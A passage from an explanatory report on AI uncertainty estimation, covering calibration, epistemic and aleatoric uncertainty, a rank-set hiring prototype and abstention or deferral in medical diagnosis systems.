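| 96% on 50 answers (48 right) and 64% on 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
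| 99% on the 80 right answers and 90% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A system that reports 80% confidence in every answer, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence can't help decide which cases to send to a human, since any cut-off sends either all of them or none. A system that reports 99% confidence in its correct answers and 90% in its 20 mistakes is badly overconfident about those mistakes, yet a hospital that sent every answer below 95% to a doctor would catch them all. The hospital would have to know where to put the cut-off, and a doctor who took the 90% literally would be misled.

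Most real signals are well short of perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated system that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

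Medical researchers often use AUROC for a different purpose, to measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will fall ill from those who won't. A model can rank patients correctly and still overstate everyone's risk. Readers may not find out, because many models are reported without a measure of calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates of illness. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review which found that 63% of models were reported with a measure of discrimination and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

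### Noise and ignorance

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the model has seen many similar cases, split evenly between two outcomes, or that it has seen no similar cases. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with training cases scattered over a plane and marked as crosses or circles. One test point lies among many crosses and circles in equal proportion, and another lies far from all of them. An ordinary classifier can give both points 0.5, and therefore the same entropy of 1 bit.

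Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the world aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Kaplan and colleagues separate the two by counting evidence. With K possible outcomes and N relevant past cases, their measure of ignorance is K / (N + K). For a lender predicting repayment or default, K is 2. If the lender has seen 50 repayments and 50 defaults among similar borrowers, its ignorance is 2/102, or about 0.02. If it has seen no similar borrowers, its ignorance is 2/2, or 1. The estimated chance of repayment is 0.5 in both cases. Deciding which past cases count as similar is harder than calculating the measure.

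The distinction is important to Humble AI because ignorance and noise need different remedies. Trial loans, as in Wei's lending rule, help with ignorance but do little about noise. But what counts as noise depends on the facts on file. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), a review whose prose he generated with a language model, William Fauriat points out that analysts choose where the boundary lies, since a finer analysis can turn noise into something they could find out. In the earlier example, the outcome for the applicant whose CV gave a probability of 0.55 seemed close to random until she supplied a work sample. More information about a person can therefore be worth seeking even when the aleatoric figure is high.

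### Splitting entropy with an ensemble

The usual way to estimate the two parts is with an ensemble, a set of models that do the same task. Their developers generally train them on the same data from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard split:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric part = the average of the members' own entropies
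- epistemic part = the total minus the aleatoric part

The models in an ensemble should agree where data was plentiful and disagree where it was scarce. For example, two models might estimate the probability that a borrower will repay. If both give 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of that average, is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part, which reflects what the models don't know, is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement and count as epistemic.

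### Why the split is unreliable

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble may not measure what a system does not know. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, observe that members trained on one dataset differ only through chance in training, such as the order of the cases. Their disagreement therefore leaves out how much the answer would change with a different dataset. To measure this, they simulated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ten-member ensemble varied much less than all 200 networks together. Where the true curve was hard to learn but almost free of noise, the members also made the same mistake, and the method for separating ignorance from noise counted it as noise. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

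*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a sharper example, put here in lending terms. A bank that has lent only to salaried workers receives an application from a seasonal worker. Either 90% of seasonal workers repay or 90% default, and the bank has no idea which. A few loans to seasonal workers would settle the question, but another million to salaried workers would not. The correct split of the uncertainty is the same as for the models at 0.9 and 0.1 above, with 0.53 bits of ignorance.

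Young trained ensembles of eight networks on simulated problems of this form. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true figure stayed at 0.53. With good training, every network gave the sensible answer of 0.5, so the networks no longer disagreed and the full bit of uncertainty was attributed to noise. A bank that believed this estimate would see no point in a trial loan, which is the only thing that would help. The result depends on networks that learn from many simulated problems. For ordinary ensembles, Young uses a simple linear model to show that disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses, so it can be too large or too small.

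*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the trouble is arithmetic, because the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot vary freely when the ensemble's members are confident. If four of five models give a "yes" 100% and the fifth gives it 90%, the aleatoric part is 0.09 bits and the epistemic part 0.05, even though the case is unusual only because one model differs from the others. In the paper's image tests, the epistemic share fell to about 20% of the total for the largest networks. Bigger ensembles reduced the problem but required more computing.

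*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how much the two kinds of uncertainty are confused in practice, using twelve methods meant to separate them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images similarly, with a correlation of 0.78 or more, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper estimated that a correlation of at most 0.45 was unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in that collection.

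Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, found less entanglement in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They kept the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. The true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often rose and fell together, and many of the 17 methods added little extra correlation when judged against one common definition of epistemic uncertainty. The estimates' correlation with the true values still varied, from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The methods predicted quantities rather than classes, so these findings don't directly contradict the ImageNet results.

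Researchers also disagree about what the epistemic part should measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the criticism that this part is not highest under complete ignorance. It would be about 0.28 bits if the ensemble members' predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 1 bit if half the members were certain of "yes" and half of "no". Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that this results from the choice of penalty for wrong predictions, and that a different penalty gives a different measure. A hospital or bank would still have to work out which measure it needs.

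A better split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be possible. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports much lower correlations between the two estimates after training them separately, one on prediction errors and the other on ambiguity in the labels. A system that only has to decide whether to defer can use total entropy without splitting it. The split is needed for choosing what to do next, but it should inform that choice without determining it.

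### Altering the input

Perturbation methods need only one model. They alter the input slightly, score it again and record how much the score changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a version that removes one word at a time and measures the word's importance by how much the probability falls. Image systems can crop or flip a picture. The hiring prototype hides parts of a profile and turns the resulting scores into a range of possible ranks.

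Suppose an applicant scores 0.72 and the cut-off is 0.7. If her score stays between 0.70 and 0.74 as details are removed from her application, no single detail is decisive. If it swings between 0.45 and 0.80, the outcome may depend on whether she happened to list a short course, which is a good reason for a human to look again.

But a score's sensitivity does not measure how much evidence the model has. Many models add weighted facts into a total, z, and convert it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). At z = 0 the probability is 0.50, and a change that adds 0.5 to z raises it to 0.62. At z = 6 the same change raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.9985. In the example of the crosses and circles, the point in the middle of the mixed cases is near z = 0, so its score is sensitive even though the model has plenty of evidence there. A point far from all the data can easily have a z of 6,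 and its score will hardly move. The method would then make the score look more reliable at the far point, where the model has the least evidence.

Sensitivity can also be appropriate. A score for a nursing job should fall when the nursing qualification is removed. A stable score can come from a model that gives everyone 0.6 or ignores the removed fact. The developer also has to decide how much to alter. A profile with half its entries missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so its score may mainly reflect how the model handles blanks.

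### Unfamiliar people and faulty labels

Every measure so far comes from the model's outputs, the past data or both, so it can be unreliable when a new case is unlike the old ones. A model calibrated on last year's applicants may not be calibrated for applicants from a country where the employer has never recruited. Ensembles and other methods are supposed to detect such unfamiliar cases, and Wizgall and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained the 17 methods on white wines and checked whether the estimates of epistemic uncertainty were higher for red ones. The best methods reached an AUROC of 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data.

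The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds stood out by their combinations of features. The best result, from an ensemble, fell to 0.67, and many methods were close to 0.5. A classifier trained specifically to tell red from white still scored 0.95, so the difference was detectable. Similarly, an applicant may have an ordinary age, salary and number of jobs, but in a combination that does not appear in the training data.

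Faulty labels are even harder to detect. Suppose 80% of a group of employees did their jobs well, but prejudiced supervisors recorded success for only 60%. A model trained on those records will give similar applicants a 0.6 chance of success. Testing it against the same supervisors' records will show a calibration error of zero, though the real error is 0.2. Models in an ensemble will agree because they all learned from the same records, and small changes to a CV may not change the score. The employer could find the error only with evidence from another source, such as output figures or ratings by people who did not know whom they were rating.

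### The wrong target and the unrecorded fact

A model can also be accurate about the wrong question. Even with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 1, the pymetrics models would have been right only about who resembled an employer's current staff. The employer could not have learned from the entropy whether someone unlike the staff could do the job, because that outcome was never one of the classes. Fauriat claims more generally that whatever an analyst leaves out of a model does not widen the error bars but "does not appear at all".

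A fact missing from a model's data can still affect its scores as noise. Suppose 200 loan applicants have the same missed payments. Half missed them because they were in hospital, and 95 of those 100 would repay. Of the other 100, 55 would repay. A model that receives only the payment record gives all 200 a score of 0.75, which is correct for the group. The hospital stays add noise that pulls the score towards the middle, but the score cannot show that one question about why applicants missed payments would separate a group the bank should accept from a group it should refuse. A fact that never varied in the past data, such as low unemployment in all the years the loans date from, does not appear even as noise.

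Someone outside the model has to supply the information it lacks. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a human expert lists the plausible answers before the AI refines the list, partly because experts have knowledge that the data lacks. A loan officer might guess that illness caused an applicant to miss three payments in a row, but the applicant knows the reason, and the bank can ask her.

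## How were the principles built into a hiring tool?

Nair and colleagues could only send a profile to a hiring platform's model and read the score that came back, so they had to estimate the uncertainty from the scores alone. Three of Knowles's four co-authors work at IBM Research in Dublin, and the fourth works at the recruitment-software company Workable. The paper doesn't name the platform, but *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees*, a page on the European Commission's research website CORDIS, lists Workable as a test case in AutoFair, the EU project that funded the work.

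The prototype covers one step of hiring, screening applications. The platform scores every profile against the job description and sorts the candidates by score. The recruiter reads from the top for as long as time allows. The candidate in 60th place may have scored almost the same as the one in 40th, but a plain list shows only the order.

### From one score to many ranks

Nair and colleagues replaced the single rank with a rank set, which lists the ranks a candidate could take and gives each a probability. Their software builds it in four steps:

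1. It hides a random selection of entries in a candidate's profile and sends the rest to the platform's model for a new score.
2. It repeats this until every candidate has a spread of scores.
3. It draws one score at random from each candidate's spread and sorts the candidates by the scores it drew, which gives one possible ranking.
4. It makes many such draws and counts how often each candidate lands in each position.

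If a candidate comes third in 120 out of 1,000 draws, her probability of ranking third is 0.12. The probabilities fill a large table in which p_ij is the chance that candidate i takes rank j, and each row is one candidate's rank set. The software then calculates three numbers for each row:

expected rank: R_i = Σ_j j × p_ij

entropy: H_i = −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij

variance: V_i = Σ_j (j − R_i)² × p_ij

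(The entropy formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign and adds over candidates instead of ranks. Even with the sign restored, it would measure how many candidates compete for one position, not how uncertain one candidate's position is.)

Here is a pool of three invented candidates. The entropies use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

| Candidate | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd | Expected rank | Entropy | Variance |
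|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Candidate A is fairly safe in first place. B and C are only 0.2 of a place apart, which a recruiter could not tell from a simple ranked list. Which of the two has the more uncertain rank also depends on the measure. B has the higher entropy because B's chances are spread more evenly across the ranks, while C has the higher variance because C has more chance of landing far from C's average rank. Entropy doesn't account for the distance between ranks, which hardly matters in a pool of three but can matter a lot in a pool of 1,000.

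Nair and colleagues also tried to calculate the single most likely ranking, which for this pool would be A, B, C. They found the result uninformative when candidates' ranks varied widely.

### Two lists on the recruiter's screen

Recruiters are used to ranked lists, so the prototype keeps them. The recruiter opens a job and sees the usual matches, with a switch that turns on the humble mode. This mode changes which candidates appear as well as their order. The main table sorts candidates by expected rank, and a second table shows candidates with high entropy. The recruiter can raise or lower the share of these high-entropy candidates.

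The main table orders candidates by expected rank, with no bonus for uncertainty. Expected rank is an average, so a candidate who would otherwise come first can only lose places when her rank varies. The exploring model of Li and colleagues, by contrast, favored uncertain candidates by scoring applicants optimistically.

Suppose an applicant's case rests on one unusual certificate, which the software hides in half the draws. She ranks first of 101 candidates when it is visible and last when it is hidden, so her expected rank is (1 + 101) / 2, or 51. The other 100 candidates have steady scores. The best of them ranks first and second equally often, for an expected rank of 1.5, and the 50th best has an expected rank of 50.5. She therefore places 51st, and a recruiter who reads only the first 50 profiles in the main table will miss the person whom the ordinary list put first.

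The second table doesn't single her out, as it should, because it sorts candidates by entropy, which ignores how far apart their possible ranks are. She and her 100 rivals each have an even chance of taking either of two ranks, so all 101 have the same entropy of 0.69 nats, even though her variance is 2,500 and theirs is 0.25. Sorting by entropy can also place candidates with no prospects well above her. In a pool of 1,000, a candidate who is equally likely to take any rank from 600 to 900 has an entropy of 5.7 nats but no chance of reaching the top 50. The paper mentions no filter to keep him out of the second table.

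This example is extreme, and the paper does not report how many entries the software hides at a time, so it is hard to tell how often something similar would happen. But the people most at risk are the ones Humble AI is supposed to help. A conventional CV often gives the same evidence several times, through the degree, the employer and the job title, so losing one entry does little damage. An applicant who took an unusual route may have only one strong qualification. The rank table already contains a better measure for her, the total probability of a place in the top 50. Hers is 0.5, and the probability for the candidate ranked between 600 and 900 is zero.

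### What changed in 16 job listings

Nair and colleagues ran the method on real job descriptions from the platform and anonymised profiles. Each pool had 1,000 candidates, and the recruiter could see 50 of them. They compared the ordinary ranking with the new one for 16 listings using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of candidates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity ranged from 0 to 0.695, with a median of about 0.15.

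The paper does not specify which part of the rankings it compared, but all 16 values fit a comparison of the two top-50 lists. Two such lists that share s names would have a similarity of s / (100 − s), so the median would mean about 13 shared names out of 50.

| Job listing | Similarity | Names on both lists | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical warehouse associate | 0.695 | 41 | 2.89 |
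| Office administrator | 0.316 | 24 | 3.47 |
| Data engineer (first listing) | 0.176 | 15 | 3.15 |
| ReactJS developer | 0.136 | 12 | 3.50 |
| Data engineer (second listing) | 0.042 | 4 | 3.21 |
| Sales executive | 0.010 | 1 | 3.18 |
| Business development and sponsorships manager | 0 | 0 | 3.09 |

Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 1,000 people would share 2.5 names on average. In five of the 16 listings, the two rankings shared five names or fewer, so they agreed little more than they would by chance. The two data engineer listings also differed in how stable their rankings were, which suggests that the type of job does not determine stability.

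Nair and colleagues conclude that the platform's choice of which candidates to put forward can be arbitrary, and that this supports their case for caution. They add that most candidates' rank sets overlap so much that the candidates are indistinguishable, with the strongest forming clusters. If that is right, an employer has little reason to prefer the 45th candidate to the 55th and might as well choose between them at random.

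The overlap may also be low because masking removes relevant information from the profiles. One listing sought a translator from English into Galician, Basque and Catalan, and its two lists shared 11 names. A profile that no longer mentions Basque should rank lower for that job, whether or not its original score was sound. Disagreement between the two lists also isn't evidence of which one is better.

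The entropies are hard to reconcile with the overlap between the two lists. Mean entropy for the 16 listings ran from 2.7 to 3.7, though the paper does not state the base of the logarithm. An entropy of 3.2, the middle of that range, is equivalent to a candidate being spread evenly over about 25 ranks if the unit is nats, or about nine if it is bits. A candidate who moves within a band of 25 places should usually stay on a list of 50 or stay off it, so the two lists should share most of their names. Masking may move people to quite different positions instead of shifting them around their old ones, or the ranks in each set may be few but far apart.

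Nair and colleagues ignore probabilities below 0.01, which may also contribute. A candidate spread evenly over 200 ranks has a probability of 0.005 at each, so this rule would delete all of that candidate's probabilities. If the software calculates entropy after the deletion, a candidate whose rank is among the most uncertain in the pool will appear to have no uncertainty. If it also calculates expected rank after the deletion, the result will be zero and the candidate will go to the top of the main table. The paper does not say when the deletion happens.

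### How much would the ranking move with nothing hidden?

The comparison also needs a baseline from repeated runs on complete profiles, because some models score the same profile differently each time. Nair and colleagues report no such runs.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers had four systems score the same 572 CVs seven times. They averaged each candidate's seven scores, took the best five candidates in each pool as a reference list, and counted how many of them were missing from the top five in a typical run. Of OpenAI's two models, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 18.3% of the reference list and GPT-6 Luna missed 29.6%, partly because both gave many candidates tied scores at the cut-off. The other two systems, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text, were much steadier, with JEV missing 2.9% and Laya missing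 none.

If the platform's model resembles GPT-6 Luna, some of the movement that Nair and colleagues attribute to masking would occur without it, and a few repeated runs on unmasked CVs would measure how much. If it resembles Laya, masking caused all of the movement. But a ranking can be stable across runs and still be unreliable. Laya gave each CV the same score on every run, yet when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line about the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 11.8% and 23.5% of its top-five candidates fell out of the top five, depending on what they added.

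Another way to test a score is to rewrite a CV without changing the candidate's qualifications. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced each CV in five versions. The original used bullet points. They made the other four by padding the text, turning it into paragraphs, having AI polish the prose, or scrambling the layout as a bad file conversion might. An automatic check rejected versions that altered the qualifications.

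Language models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. A new version of the CVs changed the result for 28.5% to 45.6% of pairs, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, put the stronger candidate first 78.1% of the time, but its result still changed for 29.6% of pairs. These figures somewhat overstate the problem. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design, and a tie that became a slight preference counted as a change. The models were also small, and they were old by late 2026.

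The method would still suit a humble hiring tool. When rewriting leaves the qualifications unchanged, any change in the order is a fault in the scoring. Masking removes facts, so a change in the order could also be a reasonable reaction to what is missing. A platform could feed the scores for several rewritten versions into the same random draws and build rank sets from them. It would have to pay for the rewriting and check that no version had gained or lost a qualification.

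### Does the new ranking come closer to the truth?

Nobody knows the correct order of 1,000 real applicants, so Nair and colleagues tested their method on artificial candidates whose true order they had set. They drew noisy scores from a normal distribution around each candidate's true score, then ranked the candidates once by a single noisy score and once by average rank over many draws. They compared each ranking with the true one using rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. Over 30 trials, the single-score ranking moved further from the true order as the noise increased, while the ranking by average rank stayed much closer to it.

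That result was almost guaranteed. If independent scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n scores has a standard error of σ/√n. With a σ of 10 points and 100 scores, the typical error falls from 10 points to 1. The test confirms that the software averages properly, but it uses many scores centred on the right answer, which a real platform lacks.

An applicant's suitability might be 80, but the model underrates her by 8 points because few people like her appear in its training data. Her scores vary around 72. Averaging 100 of them gives a figure within about a point of 72, so the tool would report a narrow spread around the wrong answer. Nair and colleagues connect their test to hiring by saying that non-traditional backgrounds, bias towards prestigious institutions and the way candidates describe their expertise all make scores noisy. The last may well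 be noise, but bias towards prestigious institutions lowers the same people's scores every time, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Masking might reduce the disadvantage a little. If the model penalises a university, hiding the university's name in half the draws halves the penalty. But the same masking also halves the credit for a relevant degree, and it does little if the disadvantage also arises from a candidate's past employers, address and hobbies.

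The earlier work that inspired the hiring tool had a way to deal with this problem. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, wanted to rank language models by how often people prefer their answers. Human judgements are expensive, so developers often let a strong language model judge instead, even though its preferences may differ from people's. Chatzi and colleagues collected a large set of judgements from such a model and a small set of cases that both the model and humans had judged. In its simplest form, their correction is

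corrected estimate = model's average on the large set − (model's average − human average on the small set).

If the judge prefers a system's answers 70% of the time in both sets, but humans prefer them only 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 60%. The method then works out which systems it can confidently place above or below one another. With ten systems, one that is clearly worse than two others and clearly better than five has a rank set of third to fifth. As the number of human judgements grows, the method guarantees that the rank sets cover the true human ranking with at least the probability the user chooses, such as 95%. Rank sets built from the model's judgements alone were often inconsistent with human preferences.

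The hiring tool builds its rank sets from the model's scores alone. A probability of 0.12 for third place therefore describes how the model behaves when entries are missing, not the chance that the candidate is third best. An employer could get closer to the original guarantee by having interviewers assess a random sample of applicants, including low-ranked ones, without seeing the scores. Comparing their ratings with the model's would show, for example, whether the model rated people with unusual careers 8 points lower than the interviewers did. The corrected ranking would still reflect the interviewers' own mistakes.

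### What recruiters thought of it

Nair and colleagues presented the prototype at a half-day workshop with 30 people, including recruiters, other human-resources staff and policy makers. The workshop was part of a "living lab", which CORDIS describes as a working group that brings public authorities, businesses, charities and policy makers into the research. The team then asked participants what hiring problems the rank-set charts revealed, what they liked and disliked, and whether the approach created new problems. The participants were judging a demonstration, and the paper does not describe anyone using the tool to fill a job.

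They were receptive to the idea, but one of them noticed a problem with the second table. High entropy is supposed to describe the model's limits, yet a recruiter who sees a separate group of "uncertain" candidates may conclude that the candidates themselves are doubtful, which is the kind of misrecognition the design was meant to prevent. Nair and colleagues suggest mixing the two groups in one list. That would remove the stigma, but if the list has no other sign of uncertainty, the recruiter will also lose the warning that some profiles need a closer look. A note about the cause, such as "the system has seen few applicants from this industry", might keep the warning and make clear that the doubt is about the model. Masking cannot supply such a note because it does not count how many similar people the model has seen.

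The recruiters also described uncertainty that the tool does not measure. They often go back to the hiring department to clarify what it wants, and they revise their criteria as they talk to candidates. The prototype alters the candidates' profiles but leaves the job description fixed. A recruiter who is unsure whether the job needs two or five years' experience might learn more from seeing how the list changes when that requirement changes.

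Much of the discussion was about what CVs leave out. Recruiters said they infer things a CV doesn't state. For example, a focus on measurable results may indicate structured thinking, which software is likely to miss. They may be right, although this could also reward people who have had good advice on writing CVs. The recruiters also wanted hiring platforms to consider soft skills. The platform's specialists replied that candidates only mention the soft skills they claim to have. Nobody writes that they work badly in a team, so the presence or absence of a claim about teamwork gives a model little information, and hiding that line tests very little.

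The practical concern was time, since recruiters make these decisions in a hurry and cannot review many profiles in detail. Participants also expected users to need training. Nair and colleagues accept that the humble mode takes more mental effort and want to study whether that effort leads to more trust in the results.

A favourable discussion is weak evidence on that question, because people can like a screen and still misread it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, measured perception and understanding separately in an online experiment with 410 human-resources managers in Germany. They compared plain recruiting dashboards with versions that added explanations of the AI's recommendations. The same design could test the participant's worry by showing recruiters rank sets instead of explanations and asking whether a wide spread of ranks describes the software or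 the candidate.

### The test that is still missing

Nair and colleagues have no data on whether the candidates their method brought up were suitable for the jobs, or on whether recruiters would rely on the humble list sensibly. They acknowledge the first gap, noting that the true outcome of a screening decision is unknown. As of April 2026, AutoFair's publication list on CORDIS included no later user study of the tool.

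Outcomes are difficult but not impossible to collect. Li and colleagues used a company's own hiring records, and similar records from a platform's clients would allow a first check. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment AI, separates studies that measure hiring quality from those that do not. One ranking system raised an online conversion rate by 17.29%, which the review treats as evidence about behaviour on the platform, not about the quality of the people hired. The review also describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to human or AI interviewers. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human ones, and 18% more people started work and stayed at least a month. The trial covered one provider and one type of job.

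A smaller experiment would be enough to start with. In *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw only CVs, while others also received a report on an interview that an AI had conducted. The candidates on both groups' shortlists then had a final interview with people who did not know how the candidates had been chosen. Those shortlisted with the help of the report passed at a substantially higher rate. Recruiters with the report chose candidates with lower CV scores and better technical skills, so some of the benefit came from people whose CVs understated their ability. Unlike the humble mode, the report gave recruiters new facts about the candidates.

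An employer would test the humble mode in this way by randomly assigning recruiters to the ordinary list or the humble one and sending everyone they shortlisted to the same blind interview. A third group should work from 50 profiles drawn at random. In several of the 16 listings, the humble list barely overlapped with the ordinary one, so without the third group it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from measuring uncertainty or from showing recruiters different people.

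## What should happen to cases the system cannot decide?

When a system cannot tell whether an applicant is suitable, the employer still has to decide what to do with the application. Each option helps some people at the expense of others.

| Response | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Decide anyway | The organisation, which saves time | People the system gets wrong |
| Ask for more facts | People whose records understate their ability | Applicants, in effort and privacy |
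| Accept some people on trial | Those who do well, and later applicants like them | The organisation, and those who fail |
| Defer to a human | People the human would judge more accurately | The reviewer, and people who wait |
| Draw lots | Candidates just below the cut-off | Candidates just above it |

Being sceptical and curious already means gathering more facts and accepting some cases on trial. Passing a case to a human is worthwhile only if the human does better than the system, and a lottery is worthwhile only if chance is a fair way to choose.

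### Abstaining above a limit

The simplest kind of deferral is selective prediction, in which the system withholds its answer whenever its uncertainty is above a set limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a system that sorts brain scans into four classes and withholds an answer if the highest probability is below 0.6 or the entropy is above 1.0. Before any answers were withheld, the system made 34 errors on 1,000 scans. It withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, which left 22 errors among 982 answers. Coverage, the share of cases answered, was 98.2%. Selective risk, the error rate among those answers, was 2.24%, down from 3.40% when the system answered every case.

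Nearly two-thirds of the errors remained because the system was confident in those wrong answers. The 2.24% error rate also leaves out the 18 withheld scans, which somebody still has to read. The total is 22 errors if a radiologist reads all of them correctly, but still 34 if she does no better than the system.

Deferring cases by entropy can also select the wrong ones when one error is worse than the other. The bank that counts a default as 9 and a wrong refusal as 1 lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 0.9. An applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 0.88 chance has 0.53 bits. With a limit of 0.6 bits, the bank would send the first to a loan officer and refuse the second automatically. But the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 units for the first applicant and 0.88 for the second, so the officer should review the second instead. A bank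 that wants to avoid misrecognition should defer the cases closest to its lending threshold.

### Lung slides and chest X-rays

TRUECAM, the framework in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. It lets the user choose a target error rate instead of an entropy limit. It then uses conformal prediction, a method that sets the limit from cases whose answers are known. For each of 100 such patients, the software calculates a score by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the true type from 1. For a target error rate of 5%, the limit is the 96th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system lists every type with a probability of at least 0.3. A patient with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gets one answer. A patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, which doesn't settle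 the diagnosis, so the case goes to a pathologist.

If new patients resemble the 100, the list will contain the right type at least 95% of the time on average. But a list of both types can't be wrong, so all the errors occur among patients who get a single answer, and their error rate can be above 5%.

In tests on 89 patients, the original model misclassified 14 on average, while TRUECAM misclassified fewer than four and deferred about 15. Deferral accounts for only about half of the improvement. TRUECAM also uses a better model and discards ambiguous parts of each slide, and the accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report imply that these changes alone would have cut the errors to about nine. Pathologists would therefore review about 15 patients to catch about five mistakes. Stricter targets lead to far more deferrals. With a 99% target, a version that kept the ambiguous parts gave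 a single correct answer for fewer than 40 of the 89 patients.

The guarantee also fails when the new cases are of a different kind. Zhang and colleagues mixed in an equal number of slides from non-cancerous tissue, for which neither cancer type could be right, and the list contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time. A check for unfamiliar slides raised this to 93.1%. But to catch 98% of the non-cancerous slides, the check also had to reject 13.1% of the cancer slides.

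Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, set a limit on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for a system that checks X-rays for four conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The first version passed an image to an expert only if it was uncertain about all four conditions, while the revised version abstains on each one separately. A summary of the revision, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), gives results for 11,212 images from one hospital collection. When the system decided 70% of findings, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without a condition, rose by between 0.04 and 0.09. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, puts the gain in the published article at between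 0.07 and 0.09, and notes that radiologists must still interpret the other 30% of findings.

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that its thresholds transferred poorly to outside data and recommended checking them locally before use. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested deferral on intensive-care data. According to a news summary of the paper, poor calibration can make deferral fail, and rare conditions need particular attention.

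These studies do not show how well doctors do with the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test TRUECAM with pathologists reviewing the cases it deferred. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a 2026 study of a similar method for endoscopy images, leaves that test to future work. The X-ray gains cover only the findings that the model did not defer. A doctor's usual accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases, because it comes from a mixture of easy and hard cases, and deferral leaves the doctor with the hard ones.

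### Deferring to whoever would do better

Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguishes abstaining from learning to defer, in which the system passes a case to a human expert. A system that defers must estimate both its own accuracy and how well the expert would do. It hands over the case when the expert's expected advantage outweighs the burden of asking.

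Suppose the system is 70% likely to be right about one patient and 90% likely to be right about another, while a radiologist is 60% likely to be right about the first patient and 98% likely to be right about the second. A system that abstains when its confidence is below 80% sends her the first patient, whose chance of a correct diagnosis falls by ten points, and keeps the second, who would have gained eight points from her reading. With learning to defer, the system would keep the first patient and send her the second.

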